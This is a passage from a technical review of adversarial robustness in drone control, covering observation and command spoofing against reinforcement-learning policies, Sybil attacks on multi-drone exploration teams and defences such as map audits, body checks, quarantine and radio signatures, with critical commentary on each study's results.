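Andam and colleagues also found that the settings that produce the strongest learned attacker against one policy often produce a weak one against another. A policy can therefore appear robust because nobody tuned the attacker to it. Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. Zongo and colleagues tested their robust policy against a single attack formula, apparently the one it had trained against.

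## Switching policies and correcting commands in flight

Robust training ends before the flight, so designers have to guess which attacks the policy will face. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) trains several policies against different disturbances and uses an algorithm to switch between them as the attack changes. The simulated drone flies to a goal past moving obstacles, such as other drones, that broadcast their positions and velocities. The policy steers it indirectly, by setting three parameters of a hand-written method that computes the path as if a fluid were carrying the drone towards the goal and around the obstacles.

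### Action-robust training

The policies differ in how much control they shared with an adversary during training. The adversary is a second policy that gains whatever reward the drone's policy loses, and the drone executes a blend of their commands:

command = (1 − α) × policy's command + α × adversary's command

If the policy commands 1 and the adversary commands −1, the drone executes 0.8 when α = 0.1 and 0.2 when α = 0.4. Panda and Guo used DDPG to train four such policies, with α from 0.1 to 0.4, and added an ordinary DDPG policy as a fifth.

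This action-robust training prepares a policy for wrong commands, but the attacks in their tests falsify observations. The two problems overlap because a false observation does harm only through the command it causes. However, if commands range from −1 to 1, an adversary with α = 0.3 can change a command by at most 0.6, while a false observation may reverse it completely.

Panda and Guo (2024) had already used action-robust training without switching in *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing*. The spoofing was meant to cause conflicts, in which aircraft come too close to each other. Panda and Guo report more conflict-free paths and fewer conflicts on average than with existing reinforcement learning methods.

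### Discounted Thompson sampling

The switching algorithm treats the policies like slot machines with unknown odds. For each policy it keeps a success score S and a failure score F, both starting at zero. Each round has three steps:

1. For each policy, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution with parameters S + a and F + b, where a and b are fixed starting values. The draws centre on the policy's record of success and vary more when the record is short.
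2. It uses the policy with the highest draw and observes a success or a failure.
3. It multiplies every score by a discount factor, 0.8 in the paper, and then adds 1 to the S or F of the policy it used.

Suppose policy A has succeeded in 80% of rounds for a long time. With a discount of 0.8, its scores settle on average at S = 4 and F = 1. Policy B hasn't flown for so long that its scores have shrunk to zero. With a = b = 1, the average draw is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2), which is 0.71 for A and 0.5 for B. The attack then changes, so that A fails and B succeeds:

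| Round | Draws for A and B | Policy used | Result | Scores of A (S, F) | Scores of B (S, F) | New average draws for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.45 | A | Failure | 3.2, 1.8 | 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.55 | A | Failure | 2.56, 2.44 | 0, 0 | 0.51, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47, 0.58 | B | Success | 2.05, 1.95 | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.67 |

With the discount, two failures bring A level with B. Without it, A might have 80 successes and 20 failures on record, and two more failures would lower its average draw only from 0.79 to 0.78. Its average would reach 0.5 only after 60 failures in a row.

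The discount also limits how reliably the algorithm can choose the best policy. S and F never add up to more than 5, and the scores of an unused policy fade. Even if A always succeeded, B would have the higher draw in about one round in seven once its scores had faded. With a fixed discount of 0.8, the probability of choosing the best policy therefore can't approach 1 while an attack stays constant, as Panda and Guo's theorem says it does.

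### Where the successes and failures come from

In this method, a failure isn't a crash or a near miss. Panda and Guo attack the observations in simulation and compare the critics' value estimates before and after the attack. They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which for two equally large samples means sorting both and averaging the gaps between matching entries. The success probability of policy k is

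pₖ = c × (smallest distance for any policy) / (distance for policy k)

with a constant c that leaves some chance of trying a worse policy. If the distances are 10 and 25 and c = 0.9, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.36. They trained the switching algorithm on such probabilities for 800 rounds at each attack strength, from ε = 0.5 to ε = 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Here ε = 1 means one standard deviation of each input, so these are large changes.

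The algorithm needs both the clean and the attacked observation to compute the distance, and only a simulator has both. The paper says that the algorithm estimates the distance online but doesn't explain how a drone would do so without the clean observation. If the algorithm kept its scores from training, an attacker couldn't falsify them, but its choices wouldn't respond to the real attack. If it treated the received observation as clean, an attacker who controlled that observation would also influence the estimate.

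A small distance doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe. As in Zongo and colleagues' attack, the critic evaluates the situation shown in the false observation, so a policy can score well while steering the drone towards an obstacle that the observation hides.

### Tests against stronger attacks

Panda and Guo trained the policies with one moving obstacle and tested them with four, over 100 episodes, under a 50-step PGD attack. They compared the switching method with ordinary DDPG, DDPG trained on observations altered by FGSM, and two earlier forms of action-robust training. In one, the adversary takes over completely with probability α, and in the other it shares control as described above.

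Average reward rose by 50%. Conflict-free flights increased by around 5% compared with training on altered observations and by 10% compared with the method in which the adversary takes over. In a single set of 100 flights, a difference of five could easily be due to chance. The policy trained on altered observations had also trained only on attacks with ε = 1, while the switching algorithm had trained with values up to 2.5.

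The α = 0.3 policy had the smallest distance at most attack strengths, and the α = 0.2 policy did best at ε = 1. The baselines don't include flying the α = 0.3 policy throughout, which would be an obvious comparison given these results. Panda and Guo tested three other ways of choosing between the policies, including Thompson sampling without a discount. These earned about the same rewards as discounted Thompson sampling, but the discounted version produced more conflict-free flights at ε = 2 and ε = 2.5.

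They also tested position spoofing, which the policies hadn't been trained on, and the switching method again earned the highest reward. The attack shifted the drone's position by a random 0.04 to 0.06 units at each step, on a course about 13 units long with a safety radius of 1.5 units around the drone. The paper doesn't specify whether the shifts accumulate. If they don't, the error is only about 3% of the safety radius.

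The paper does not report how long recovery takes after the attack changes, in either seconds or rounds. The three rounds in the example above are draws in a calculation. In flight, the algorithm might need many observations in each round before it could score a policy.

### Improvement under attack or smaller losses

An antifragile system, a term popularized by Nassim Taleb, gains from stress. Panda and Guo call a learning system antifragile if its expected reward improves over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks. An experiment could test this by measuring whether a drone performs better after a period of attack than before. Their experiment compares different policies under the same attack, so it shows smaller losses, not improvement over time. They also found that the distance between clean and attacked values grew steadily with attack strength for every policy.

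Their proof of antifragility describes a recovery. They assume that the reward under attack is at least the clean reward minus a constant times the distance. As the algorithm finds policies with smaller distances, this lower limit rises towards the clean reward. They then conclude that the reward must rise too, which doesn't follow, because the reward could fall and still stay above the limit.

The companion paper *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) uses a weaker definition of antifragility. It defines "forgetting" as the shift under attack in the critic's prediction errors, the gaps between its estimates and their training targets. A policy counts as antifragile if its forgetting changes by no more than a fixed amount from one attack strength to the next and stays below that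 of a policy that doesn't adapt. A policy that gets slightly worse with each increase in attack strength can meet this definition. The theory even assumes that reward doesn't increase as the attack gets stronger.

The training starts from an action-robust policy with α = 0.1 and attacks its observations with increasing strength, from about ε = 2 to ε = 5. At each stage, it adjusts the critic so that the critic's prediction errors resemble those from the stage before. Panda and colleagues used the policy from ε = 4 in their tests. Under PGD and GPS spoofing, they report up to 15% more reward and over 30% fewer conflicts than standard and robust baselines, which included action-robust training and adversarial meta-learning. The policy still performs worse under attack than without it, but its losses are smaller than those of the other methods.

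*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), a later version of the paper, tests the policy against two kinds of spoofing that it hadn't experienced in training. With a constant position error, the adapted policy reached its goal in 99 to 100% of flights, compared with 20 to 24% for the best robust baseline. Ordinary DDPG did better than several of the robust baselines, so preparing a policy for one attack can make it worse against another. These figures count all flights that reached the goal within 500 steps, which may include flights with conflicts on the way.

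A drone with a constant position error should arrive beside its goal, so it is surprising that the drone reaches the goal at all. The simulated fluid flow may explain this. The equations compute the flow from the drone's position, while the attack changes the policy's observation. If the simulator uses the true position to compute the flow, the hand-written part of the planner still guides the drone to the right place. Similarly, Hickling and colleagues' potential field always had the true obstacle positions.

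The second attack makes the drone appear farther from the nearest obstacle than it is. Most policies still reached the goal, and the adapted one took up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust baseline. Panda and colleagues also found the smallest gap between apparent and true clearance with the adapted policy, and they suggest it is less susceptible to the deception. But the policy doesn't estimate the drone's position, so the gap may have been smaller because the drone passed obstacles faster, leaving the false position less time to drift.

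The adaptation took 2.35 hours on a computer before any of these flights, and the policy stayed fixed during them. An attacker therefore has no warning signal to falsify, but the policy also can't adjust to an attack its training didn't prepare it for.

### Inferring an attack from past sensor readings

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a drone's recent sensor readings to work out how an attack is affecting the drone. It controls a quadcopter's flight to a given waypoint but doesn't plan the route. It uses five sensors whose readings an attacker might falsify: GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and a camera-based speed sensor.

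Training has two stages. In the first, a network called the teacher encoder receives the drone's state together with details that only the simulator has: which sensor is under attack, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The encoder condenses these into 20 values with an estimate of their uncertainty, and PPO trains the control policy on those values.

In the second stage, a student encoder learns to reproduce the teacher's list from the last 200 sensor states alone. It also learns to make the policy issue the same commands it would issue with the teacher's list. In flight, the student replaces the teacher, while the policy stays the same.

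The student can detect a GPS error if, for example, the reported position drifts without a matching velocity. An attacker who falsifies the readings also falsifies the history the student relies on. If the false position fits the other readings, as it can on a drone with only GPS and motion sensors, the student has no other data to correct it with.

Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy alongside an adversary. In simulation, ARMOR completed an average of 88% of missions under attack and RARL 83%, with no crashes for either. A mission counted as complete if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal. They don't report the number of flights, so the difference in completion rates could be due to chance.

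The difference was much larger for sensors not attacked in training. When trained only on GPS attacks and tested on gyroscope attacks, ARMOR policies completed 60% of missions and RARL policies completed none. When Dash and colleagues swapped the training and test attacks, ARMOR completed 70% and RARL 5%. Attacking two sensors at once, in either of two combinations not used in training, reduced ARMOR's success rate to between 50 and 55%.

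Gradual GPS attacks were also harder to withstand. ARMOR completed 80.7% of missions and RARL 63.2%, but ARMOR's average position error rose to 3.2 metres, from about 0.1 metres under the ordinary GPS attack. The tests show some protection against slow drift, though an attacker with more time than the simulated missions allowed might push the drone further off course.

### Correcting commands after the policy issues them

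ARMOR sends its commands straight to the motors, so it can't correct a command that someone changes on the way. *ASGARD*, a paper from September 2026, adds a second network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor receives the possibly altered command and tries to restore the original.

The attacker in this study exploits a memory error in the drone's software to overwrite any of four commands: pitch, roll, thrust, and a gain that scales the drone's overall speed. The sensors remain accurate. The attacker can't change the encoder, policy or monitor, because they are stored in read-only memory. The commands have to be stored in writable memory, because the policy computes new ones at every step.

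However, the monitor's output and the information it uses to correct the command also change at every step, so an attacker who can overwrite the policy's commands might overwrite the monitor's instead. The paper claims only that the monitor shortens the time available for tampering.

ASGARD uses the same two training stages as ARMOR, but the teacher encoder receives details of the attack on the commands. In flight, the student encoder condenses the last 80 steps of the drone's motion and executed commands into 15 values. The policy uses these to choose a command, and another part of the network predicts the state the command should produce. The monitor takes the 15 values, the prediction and the received command, and outputs a corrected command at every step, so it doesn't need an alarm.

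Since the monitor receives the same 15 values as the policy, it could in principle run a second copy of the policy beside the motors and ignore the command it received. This would restore the original command exactly if the attacker couldn't reach the second copy. The paper doesn't compare the monitor with this simpler solution.

The researchers tested ASGARD only in simulation. The table gives the share of missions completed:

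| Commands attacked | Ordinary policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | 0% | 0% | 67% |

ASGARD never crashed when the attack changed only one command, but it crashed in 10% of flights when the attack changed all four at once. The paper calls this combined attack the worst case, but the combined attack changed each command by at most 1, while the separate attacks changed pitch by up to 4, thrust by up to 5 and gain by up to 15.

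ARMOR's low scores are unsurprising, because it can't correct a command after the policy has issued it. Action-robust training would be a fairer comparison, since it trains a policy on altered commands. The paper discusses this kind of defence but doesn't test it.

ASGARD also helped when attacks changed a command that had not been attacked during training. After training only on pitch attacks, it completed an average of 77% of missions under attacks on the other three commands, compared with 49% for ARMOR. After training only on gain attacks, it completed 74%, compared with 31%, but its success under pitch attacks was 44%. The drop suggests that the monitor relies on the received command, because a monitor that only recomputed the original would perform about equally well whichever command the attacker changed.

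Against roll attacks that grew gradually, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR completed none. The encoder can detect such an attack from a growing mismatch between the commands and the drone's motion. A gust of wind or a damaged propeller can cause a similar mismatch, but the reported tests include neither. The monitor is a trained network, unlike the simple trusted monitors used in run-time assurance, so good results in these tests don't guarantee that it will always leave correct commands unchanged.

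Neither paper reports how long a drone takes to recover after an attack begins. The encoders may respond within a few steps, but their histories mix normal and attacked steps at first. At an assumed 50 steps per second, ASGARD's 80-step history would contain only attacked steps after 1.6 seconds, and ARMOR's 200-step history after 4 seconds. A drone close to a wall might hit it before then.

An attacker with access to the drone's software might also falsify the sensor readings to match the altered commands, which would remove the mismatch that ASGARD depends on. ASGARD's threat model excludes sensor attacks and ARMOR's excludes access to the software, so neither set of tests covers an attacker who alters both the commands and the sensor readings.

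## Fake drones in an exploring team

Drones that share a task rely on messages from teammates, and an attacker can send messages from teammates that don't exist. Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, simulated eight drones exploring an unknown space together while one compromised drone carried out a Sybil attack, sending messages under several extra names. These fake drones exist only in the messages, whereas Zongo and colleagues' work involved real aircraft with corrupted position reports.

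The drones in this experiment use a classical planner. Each one picks its next destination with a fixed formula and finds a route by breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start one step at a time until it reaches the goal. The attack therefore exploits the drones' trust in messages, not a flaw in learning. A learned planner that relied on the same messages would also be vulnerable.

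### How the team divides the work

Each drone builds a map of cubic cells 20 centimetres wide, using a depth camera with a range of 6 metres. It looks for frontiers, where mapped free space borders unexplored space, and prefers frontiers that are large and close. The drones send two kinds of message to avoid exploring the same place twice. A drone sends a claim to announce the frontier it is heading for, and the others avoid frontiers within 6 metres of it for 15 seconds. A drone sends a map update to share the cells it has mapped, and the others add them to their own maps.

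Each message identifies its sender only by an unsigned number. Drones may join or leave at any time, so a new number isn't suspicious and the team can't detect a fake by counting drones. Mahesh and colleagues assume that the attacker can't give a fake drone a number that belongs to a real one. The compromised drone also sends accurate map data under its own number, so the team keeps trusting it.

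A fake drone has to keep renewing a false claim to keep the honest drones away, but false map data lasts until somebody corrects it. A false wall across a doorway can therefore hide a room for the rest of the mission.

### Five attackers

| Attacker | Where the fakes claim to be | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Near the compromised drone, all from the start | Walls at random distances |
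| Strong | Within 10 m of the compromised drone at first, joining one at a time | A plausible room 8 to 14 m across |
| Stealth | Only where no honest drone can see at that moment | The same as the strong attacker |
| Targeted | At the frontiers with the most unexplored space behind them | A wall across the opening |
| Shadow | 30 cm from the reported position of a real drone | The same as the targeted attacker |

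Every attacker except the weak one also relabels 80% of the real map data that the compromised drone forwards, so that it appears to come from the fakes. This gives the fakes a mostly accurate record. Once most of the team stops trusting a fake, the attacker replaces it with a new one. Mahesh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defences work.

### Why the layout matters

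Without an attacker, the team explored an average of 99.8% of the space across 40 maps. Eight weak fakes cut this to 75.1%, eight strong ones to 86.1% and eight stealth ones to 91.4%. The weak attacker, which is the crudest, did the most damage whatever the number of fakes, probably because its fakes all start at once, before the honest drones have seen much themselves, and because the other attackers mix in so much accurate data.

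Eight weak fakes left 45% of the space unexplored in offices and 35% in tunnels, but only 12% in warehouses and 8% in forests. An office room often has a single door, and a false wall across it removes the whole room from the search. In a forest, a drone can reach the same ground from many directions, and its own camera shows that the false walls aren't there. Attacked teams at first explored almost as fast as teams without fakes, then stopped early because the rest of the map looked finished. In one office, the strong attacker's four fakes made the team stop after 233 seconds with 72% explored.

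The targeted attacker is designed for narrow openings. In three-storey buildings where only two shafts, each 2 metres wide, connected each floor to the next, its four fakes reduced the explored space to 82.3% on average. On the worst map, the team hardly got beyond the ground floor and explored 34.6%. In buildings whose floors meet around a large open atrium, the team explored 93.1% under the same attack.

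The figures for single maps are unreliable because each condition ran only once per map. When Mahesh and colleagues repeated undefended missions with more realistic flight dynamics, the drones explored 94% of one office instead of 30%, and 60% of another instead of 72%. The averages over 40 maps are better evidence.

A larger team is less affected by the same number of fake drones. Against four strong fakes, 4 drones explored 86.0% of the space, 8 drones explored 90.3% and 16 drones explored 98.6%. The larger team has enough real drones to reach the places that the fakes claim.

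### Auditing the received map

Mahesh and colleagues tested five levels of defence, each adding rules to the one before. At the first level, an audit, a drone records which identity reported each cell and compares the report with its own observation if it later sees the cell itself. A mismatch counts as an error only if the drone has seen at least 70% of the area around the cell and neither it nor a trusted teammate has made a similar report within two cells. This allows for small errors at the edges of walls.

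Once a second, the drone tests whether more than 2% of an identity's data is wrong. If it is more than 99% sure, it revokes the identity, which means it stops trusting that identity, deletes everything the identity reported and asks its neighbours to resend their maps. Mahesh and colleagues chose the 2% limit on separate calibration maps, where the worst honest drone had an error rate of 0.04% overall and 0.43% for wall cells alone.

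The test treats the identity's true error rate θ as unknown. Before any checks, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n checked cells, of which c were wrong, the probabilities for θ follow a Beta distribution, the kind that Panda and Guo's switching algorithm draws from:

Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c)

The probability that θ exceeds 2% is

P(θ > 0.02) = Σ C(n + 1, i) × 0.02ⁱ × 0.98ⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ

where i runs from 0 to c, and C(n + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n + 1. With one wrong cell out of six, the sum has two terms:

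0.98⁷ + 7 × 0.02 × 0.98⁶ = 0.868 + 0.124 = 0.992

| Cells checked | Cells wrong | Probability that the error rate exceeds 2% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.0% | Kept |
| 6 | 1 | 99.2% | Revoked |
| 45 | 3 | 98.7% | Kept |
| 45 | 4 | 99.8% | Revoked |
| 1,000 | 30 | 98.7% | Kept |
| 1,000 | 31 | 99.2% | Revoked |

With 1,000 checks, the test is reasonable and revokes an identity at an error rate of about 3%. With few checks, it is harsher than Mahesh and colleagues suggest. They write that a drone doesn't revoke an identity on thin evidence, but the starting assumption already gives a 98% probability that a stranger's error rate exceeds 2%, so a single wrong cell among the first six is enough to revoke its identity. Such small samples are uncommon in practice because a camera usually checks many cells at once, but wall cells are much rarer than empty ones.

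A starting assumption closer to the behaviour of honest drones would tolerate more errors. With Beta(1, 99), which has an average error rate of 1%, four wrong cells out of 45 would make the drone only 84% sure, and it would keep the identity. But fakes would also survive longer.

### Looking for a body

The second level adds a body check. If another drone's reported position is in plain view, the observing drone uses its camera to check for a drone there, with a margin of 40 centimetres plus the distance the other drone could have flown since its message. It again uses a Beta distribution, this time to estimate how often these checks fail, and revokes the identity once it is more than 99% sure that the failure rate is above 50%. For an identity that nobody has seen, this takes six failed checks in a row, because 1 − 0.5⁷ = 99.2%. The simulated camera finds a real body 90% of the time, so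 the chance of missing one six times in a row would be one in a million if the misses were independent, but glare or a cluttered background would probably cause several misses in a row.

This level also lets a drone vouch for an identity after checking at least 2,000 of its cells and finding at most 1% of them wrong. The drone can then use that identity's data to excuse mismatches in other identities' data. This rule seems to have helped the stealth attacker, whose fakes are never in view. In offices, the body check and vouching together raised the number of false cells from 935 to 2,168. Mahesh and colleagues think that one fake gained trusted status by sending relabelled real data, and that its data then backed up the other fakes.

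At the third level, a drone trusts an identity only after seeing its body at least once, which closes that route. The drone also tests reported wall cells separately, because many correct empty cells can hide a few false walls. If a fake reports 4,000 correct empty cells and 40 false wall cells, only about 1% of its data is wrong, but that includes every wall it reported. Drones also visit areas known only from untrusted reports, though with low priority.

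The fourth level is a quarantine. A drone ignores all map data and claims from an identity until it has seen the matching body, or until at least two other drones whose bodies it has seen report seeing that body. It stores the data in the meantime, so the work of an honest drone that joins late isn't lost.

### Exploration returns before the map is clean

The audit alone brought exploration back to 99.4% to 99.8% against four fake drones. Removing the false data was much harder. The table shows the median number of false cells in each honest drone's map under the strong attacker.

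| Environment | No attacker | No defence | Audit | Body check | Sighting | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 60 | 17,496 | 2,445 | 1,152 | 164 | 53 |
| Warehouses | 61 | 19,737 | 5,337 | 4,174 | 2,155 | 66 |
| Forests | 54 | 12,906 | 992 | 922 | 323 | 50 |
| Tunnels | 107 | 122,971 | 66,507 | 54,662 | 38,925 | 120 |

If all 2,445 cells that the audit left in the map of an office were wall, they would form about 30 metres of false wall from floor to ceiling. The map could badly mislead anyone who used it later, such as a rescue team, even though the drones had flown through almost the whole building.

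Mahesh and colleagues explain that the strong attacker's false scans agree with each other and are partly real. The numbers in tunnels may also be large because the audit can check only what a drone sees, and no drone can see inside solid rock. If a fake drone reports an open room where there is only rock, no drone ever flies past to contradict it.

The quarantine works better because it doesn't depend on contradictions. With no attacker, it slowed the team only a little, raising the time to explore 90% of a map from 134 seconds without a defence to 155 seconds. Under the strong and stealth attacks, the team needed 164 seconds with the quarantine and 213 seconds with only the sighting rule, which sends drones to check what the fakes report.

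Mahesh and colleagues chose only the 2% limit using separate maps. They picked the other thresholds by hand on maps that may include the final test maps, so the results could be slightly too favourable.

### Fakes beside real drones

A sighting proves that a drone is at the reported position, but not that it sent the message. The shadow attacker exploits this by placing each fake drone 30 centimetres from a real one. Under the quarantine, 782 false cells remained in the median map, and 38,528 in tunnels.

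The fifth level binds each body to one identity. If several identities claim to be at the same place, the one whose reported position is closest to the body is matched to it, and the others count as missing. Binding reduced the median number of false cells under the shadow attack to 57, compared with 58 for an honest team with the same defence. The team also reached 90% of the space in 163 seconds instead of 204, because it revoked the fakes early. Binding also fixed three of the ten cave maps, where between 993 and 13,871 false cells had survived the quarantine, probably because fakes in narrow passages were mistaken for real drones nearby.

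The 30-centimetre offset makes the shadow attacker fairly easy to beat. A drone flying at 1.5 metres per second is 30 centimetres ahead of its reported position when its last message is 0.2 seconds old. If a fake claimed a position slightly ahead of that report, its claim could be closer to the drone's body than the real report. Teammates would then bind the body to the fake and count the honest drone as missing, unless they had already bound the body to its real identity. Mahesh and colleagues mention such an attacker but don't test it.

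The bindings last for the whole mission, so any mistake persists. In tests on five calibration offices under the shadow attack, bindings that expired after 5 seconds left 118 to 3,253 false cells per map, compared with 45 to 61 for permanent ones.

### Two compromised drones

The defences fall short when two compromised drones work together. With four fakes each and no defence, they reduced the explored space to 76.3%. The quarantine restored it to 99.7% but left 1,386 false cells in the median map. Both compromised drones have real bodies, so the honest drones accept them as witnesses. If each reports seeing the other's fakes as well as its own, every fake has the two witnesses it needs. Mahesh and colleagues consider this the most likely cause of the false cells, though they haven't isolated it.

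They didn't test binding against collusion. It probably wouldn't solve the problem, since the false witness reports are about places the honest drones can't see. Requiring three witnesses would stop two compromised drones but not three, and honest drones would wait longer for confirmation.

### Honest drones revoked by mistake

Across all 2,350 missions, an honest drone lost a teammate's trust only twice, both times in a team of 16. In one case, a drone found four contradictions among only 45 wall cells, which is just enough for revocation under the Beta test. In the other, a drone bound a body to the wrong identity in a crowded tunnel. Each drone decides for itself which teammates to revoke, and in both cases the other 13 honest teammates kept trusting the revoked drone.

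This low number depends on the assumption that every drone knows exactly where it is. Position estimates drift, especially indoors. If a drone's estimate is off by more than 40 centimetres, or two cells, its walls appear outside the audit's tolerance. A heading error of 4 degrees has the same effect on a wall 6 metres away. Most of the drone's empty cells would still match, but the separate wall test could revoke the drone. An attacker who disturbed an honest drone's position estimate might therefore cause its teammates to reject it. Mahesh and colleagues list tolerating drift among their next steps, along with detecting teammates on real drones.

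### Signed messages and radio signatures

Digital signatures would prevent most of the attacks in this experiment. Each drone would sign its messages with a secret key, and its teammates would check the signatures against a list drawn up before take-off. A compromised drone has only its own key, so it could send messages under only one name. But somebody trusted has to issue the keys in advance, and a drone that joins later needs one too.

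If an operator can register every drone before the flight, signatures are the simpler defense against invented teammates. But signatures wouldn't stop a compromised drone from reporting false walls under its own name. The audit would be most useful here, since it might catch those reports. Mahesh and colleagues didn't test this, because their compromised drone never reports false walls under its own name.

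A team can use radio signals to detect fake identities without cryptographic keys. A signal reaches the receiver along several paths, reflecting off walls and other objects, and the pattern of paths depends on where the transmitter is. Messages from one transmitter therefore share a pattern even if they carry different names. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) reports detecting over 96% of spoofed identities this way.

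*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) uses these patterns to give each identity a trust value, the geometric mean of its pattern's differences from all the others. Suppose a receiver has messages from an honest robot and from a compromised robot that sends as both itself and a fake robot through one transmitter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the honest robot's pattern differs from each of the other two by 0.9, and those two differ from each other by 0.05. The honest robot's trust value is √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.9, while the compromised robot's own identity and its fake each get √(0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21.

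Measuring the paths usually takes several antennas, which are bulky for a small robot. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) replaces them with very light tags that alter the reflections, so that a robot with one antenna can tell transmitters apart. Its tests on real robots included attackers who colluded and varied their transmission power. Robots can also combine their neighbours' opinions to work out which members of the network are real, as in *Crowd Vetting* (2020).

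A radio check would complement the body check, because the shadow attacker's fake appears to be beside a real drone but its messages come from the compromised drone somewhere else. Nobody has tested the two checks together on these missions.

IsoRank, which Sagwal, Gupta and Gautam published in 2026, tries to identify fakes from the geometry of the positions that identities broadcast. It needs no special radio hardware, but the attacker chooses the positions that the fakes broadcast. Sagwal and Gautam also worked on the Mahesh study, but they didn't run IsoRank on the same missions, so its performance can't be compared with the audit's or the quarantine's.

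*Lightweight Distributed Sybil Detection and Whitewashing Mitigation in MANETs Using Mobility Correlation* detects fake identities in networks of mobile devices without fixed base stations by looking for identities that move together. It also addresses whitewashing, in which an attacker drops a distrusted identity and returns under a new one, as the strong attacker does. Correlated movement may be a weaker clue in an exploring team, because each fake drone can claim its own route.

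### False messages to learned policies

A Sybil attack could also hide real aircraft from a learned planner, because most policies accept only a fixed number of inputs. Zongo and colleagues' policy, for example, has room for five neighbours. If the software fills those places with the nearest reported aircraft, five nearby fakes could displace every real neighbour, leaving the policy with no information about the aircraft it might hit.

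A search of preprints from 2024 onwards turned up no test of a Sybil attack on a learned drone planner, though one may exist elsewhere. Related experiments corrupt the messages of real team members.

*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) adds a message filter to multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) policies that were already trained. Three simulated drones learned to fly in a V formation with a version of PPO for teams, on a flat map with perfect messages. The filter then learned from 100 normal flights how messages usually change from one step to the next, how well a reported position fits the previous velocity, and how far each drone stays from the centre of the formation.

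For each new message, the filter finds the most similar normal examples and calculates the local outlier factor, which compares how close those examples are to the message with how close they are to each other. If the message is unusually isolated, the filter replaces it with an average of recent values before passing it to the policy, which stays unchanged.

The filter identified corrupted messages almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of corrupted messages caught, was 0.999. But it reduced the average formation error by only 6.8%. The reduction was 9.5% for random noise, 6.8% for a constant error and 3.8% for frozen messages, which repeat old values.

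The gap has two likely causes. First, recognising a false message doesn't recover the true one, and an average of recent values lags behind when the drones manoeuvre. Second, the policy gets the drone's position and the direction to its place in the formation from the drone's own sensors, so the false messages may have done limited harm to begin with.

Rudzītis and Chiumento set the filter to flag the most unusual 5% of normal messages, so it should raise false alarms on roughly 5% of clean messages in flight. That is hard to reconcile with their reported detection accuracy of 99.9%, unless nearly all the test messages were corrupted. They also didn't test the filter against an attacker who imitates normal messages. A fake drone that reported a smooth, plausible flight would probably pass, because the filter checks only whether messages look normal, not whether the sender exists.

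In *A Joint Secure Mechanism of Multi-task Learning For A UAV Team*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) placed a detector at the ground station instead of on each drone. Every tenth of a second, the station sends each drone a new target position and receives its position, speed and attitude in return. An attacker may falsify the commands, the replies or both. The detector, a neural network, checks for unusual patterns within each drone's data, between drones and over time. It estimates which drones are under attack and whether their commands, replies or both are false, and it sends corrected commands if necessary.

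In simulation, five drones flew in circles while the attacker altered the commands to two of them. The area between the planned and actual paths was on average 65.64% smaller than with an earlier correction method. When the attacker falsified both commands and replies, the detector identified only the false commands in about 65% of its errors. Zeng and colleagues consider these errors minor because the detector still corrected the commands. They also demonstrated the system with three real drones.

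The drones in these tests follow paths set by the station, not a learned policy, and the detector was trained on the same kind of circular flight. A drone exploring an unknown building has no planned path to compare with its movements, so the detector would need to learn which of many possible routes are normal. These tests don't show whether it could.

### False maps sent to a single drone

An attacker can also send false map data to a drone that flies alone. *Homotopy-safe trajectory planning and attack detection for low-altitude UAV* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses an observer to detect this. An observer is a program that estimates a system's hidden state from its inputs and outputs. This one estimates the drone's true state, the attack and outside disturbances at the same time, and checks whether the actual measurements differ from the expected ones.

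When the system detects an attack, an optimisation algorithm, rather than a learned planner, plans a smooth path through safe corridors around the affected area. Li and colleagues tested the system in real flights and report a processing time 96.83% faster than existing methods, which would mean about a thirtieth of the time. This figure does not measure the share of attacks detected.

Flying around the affected area protects the drone if a false map hides an obstacle there. But if the attacker invented an obstacle to close a route, the detour is what the attacker wanted. Mahesh and colleagues' sighting rule instead sends drones to inspect doubtful areas, which can reopen the route but takes more time.

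## Fake identities that corrupt training

False identities can also do damage before a flight, when several drones train one policy together. *FED-UP* (Khalil and Rahman, 2022) describes such a system for drones that have to get past air defences to reach their goals. The drones explore different parts of a simulated airspace at the same time and pool what they learn, so they all learn from one drone's collision.

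### Pooled training in FED-UP

The airspace is a grid of cubes. A drone observes the cube it occupies, the 26 cubes around it, and its distance from the goals along each axis. It can move in ten directions or hover. It receives a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for hitting an obstacle or making any other move. The obstacles are fixed towers, objects that patrol fixed routes, and objects that move at random.

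Each drone trains its own network to estimate Q, the return expected after each possible action. Every few episodes, the drones send their networks' weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back to all the drones. This is called federated averaging:

w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

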